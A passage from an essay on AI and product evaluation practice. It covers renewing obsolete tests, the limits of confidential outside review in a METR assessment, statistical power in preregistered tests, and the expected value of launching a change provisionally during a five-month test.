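A test can become obsolete while its plan is still in force, as happened with METR's 38 tasks. The evaluator can avoid this by also fixing in advance how the test will be renewed. Angulo and colleagues recommend publishing the method that generates the questions, so that anyone can produce new ones. If that isn't possible, they suggest naming a date after which scores are no longer comparable. At each renewal, the evaluator should run the old and new versions on the same systems, to distinguish changes in the systems from changes in the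 test. Developers can still specialise in the kind of question the method produces, so the method also needs occasional revision.

Sealed data and confidential evidence make it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment. In most studies, the plan can be public from the start and the custodian can release the data once the test is over. Trade secrets and tests that evaluators want to reuse have to stay confidential, so an outside reviewer is usually given access instead. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the limits of outside review. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the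 important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but still have to trust METR's judgment.

Preregistration doesn't prevent a researcher from choosing an easy test. Suppose the tax company registers a test with 100 customers in each group and says the rater fails only if it does statistically significant harm. A rater that lowers the share of solved problems by 5 points would pass 89% of the time, compared with about 0.1% of the time with 5,000 customers in each group. The plan should state how likely a harmful proxy is to pass, and someone who doesn't benefit from a pass should set the threshold and choose at least one difficult condition. Registration also lets readers judge the plan for themselves, which is much harder when they see only the analysis a researcher chose to publish.

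The tax company's test takes five months, and a good change brings no benefit until it is launched. Suppose a change has an 80% chance of gaining 1 unit a month and a 20% chance of losing 3, and the company expects to use it for two years. Launching at once without a test gains 4.8 units on average. Waiting five months for a perfectly accurate test, then launching only a good change, gains 15.2. Launching at once with a small holdback and withdrawing a bad change after five months gains about 16.2. If the product will last only six months, waiting for the test gains 0.8, less than the 1.2 from launching without one.

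If the company can reverse the harm, it can launch provisionally while the test runs, as long as it sets the date and the rule for withdrawal in advance. The case for waiting is much stronger if the harm would be permanent, as with a wrong tax return that nobody can correct.
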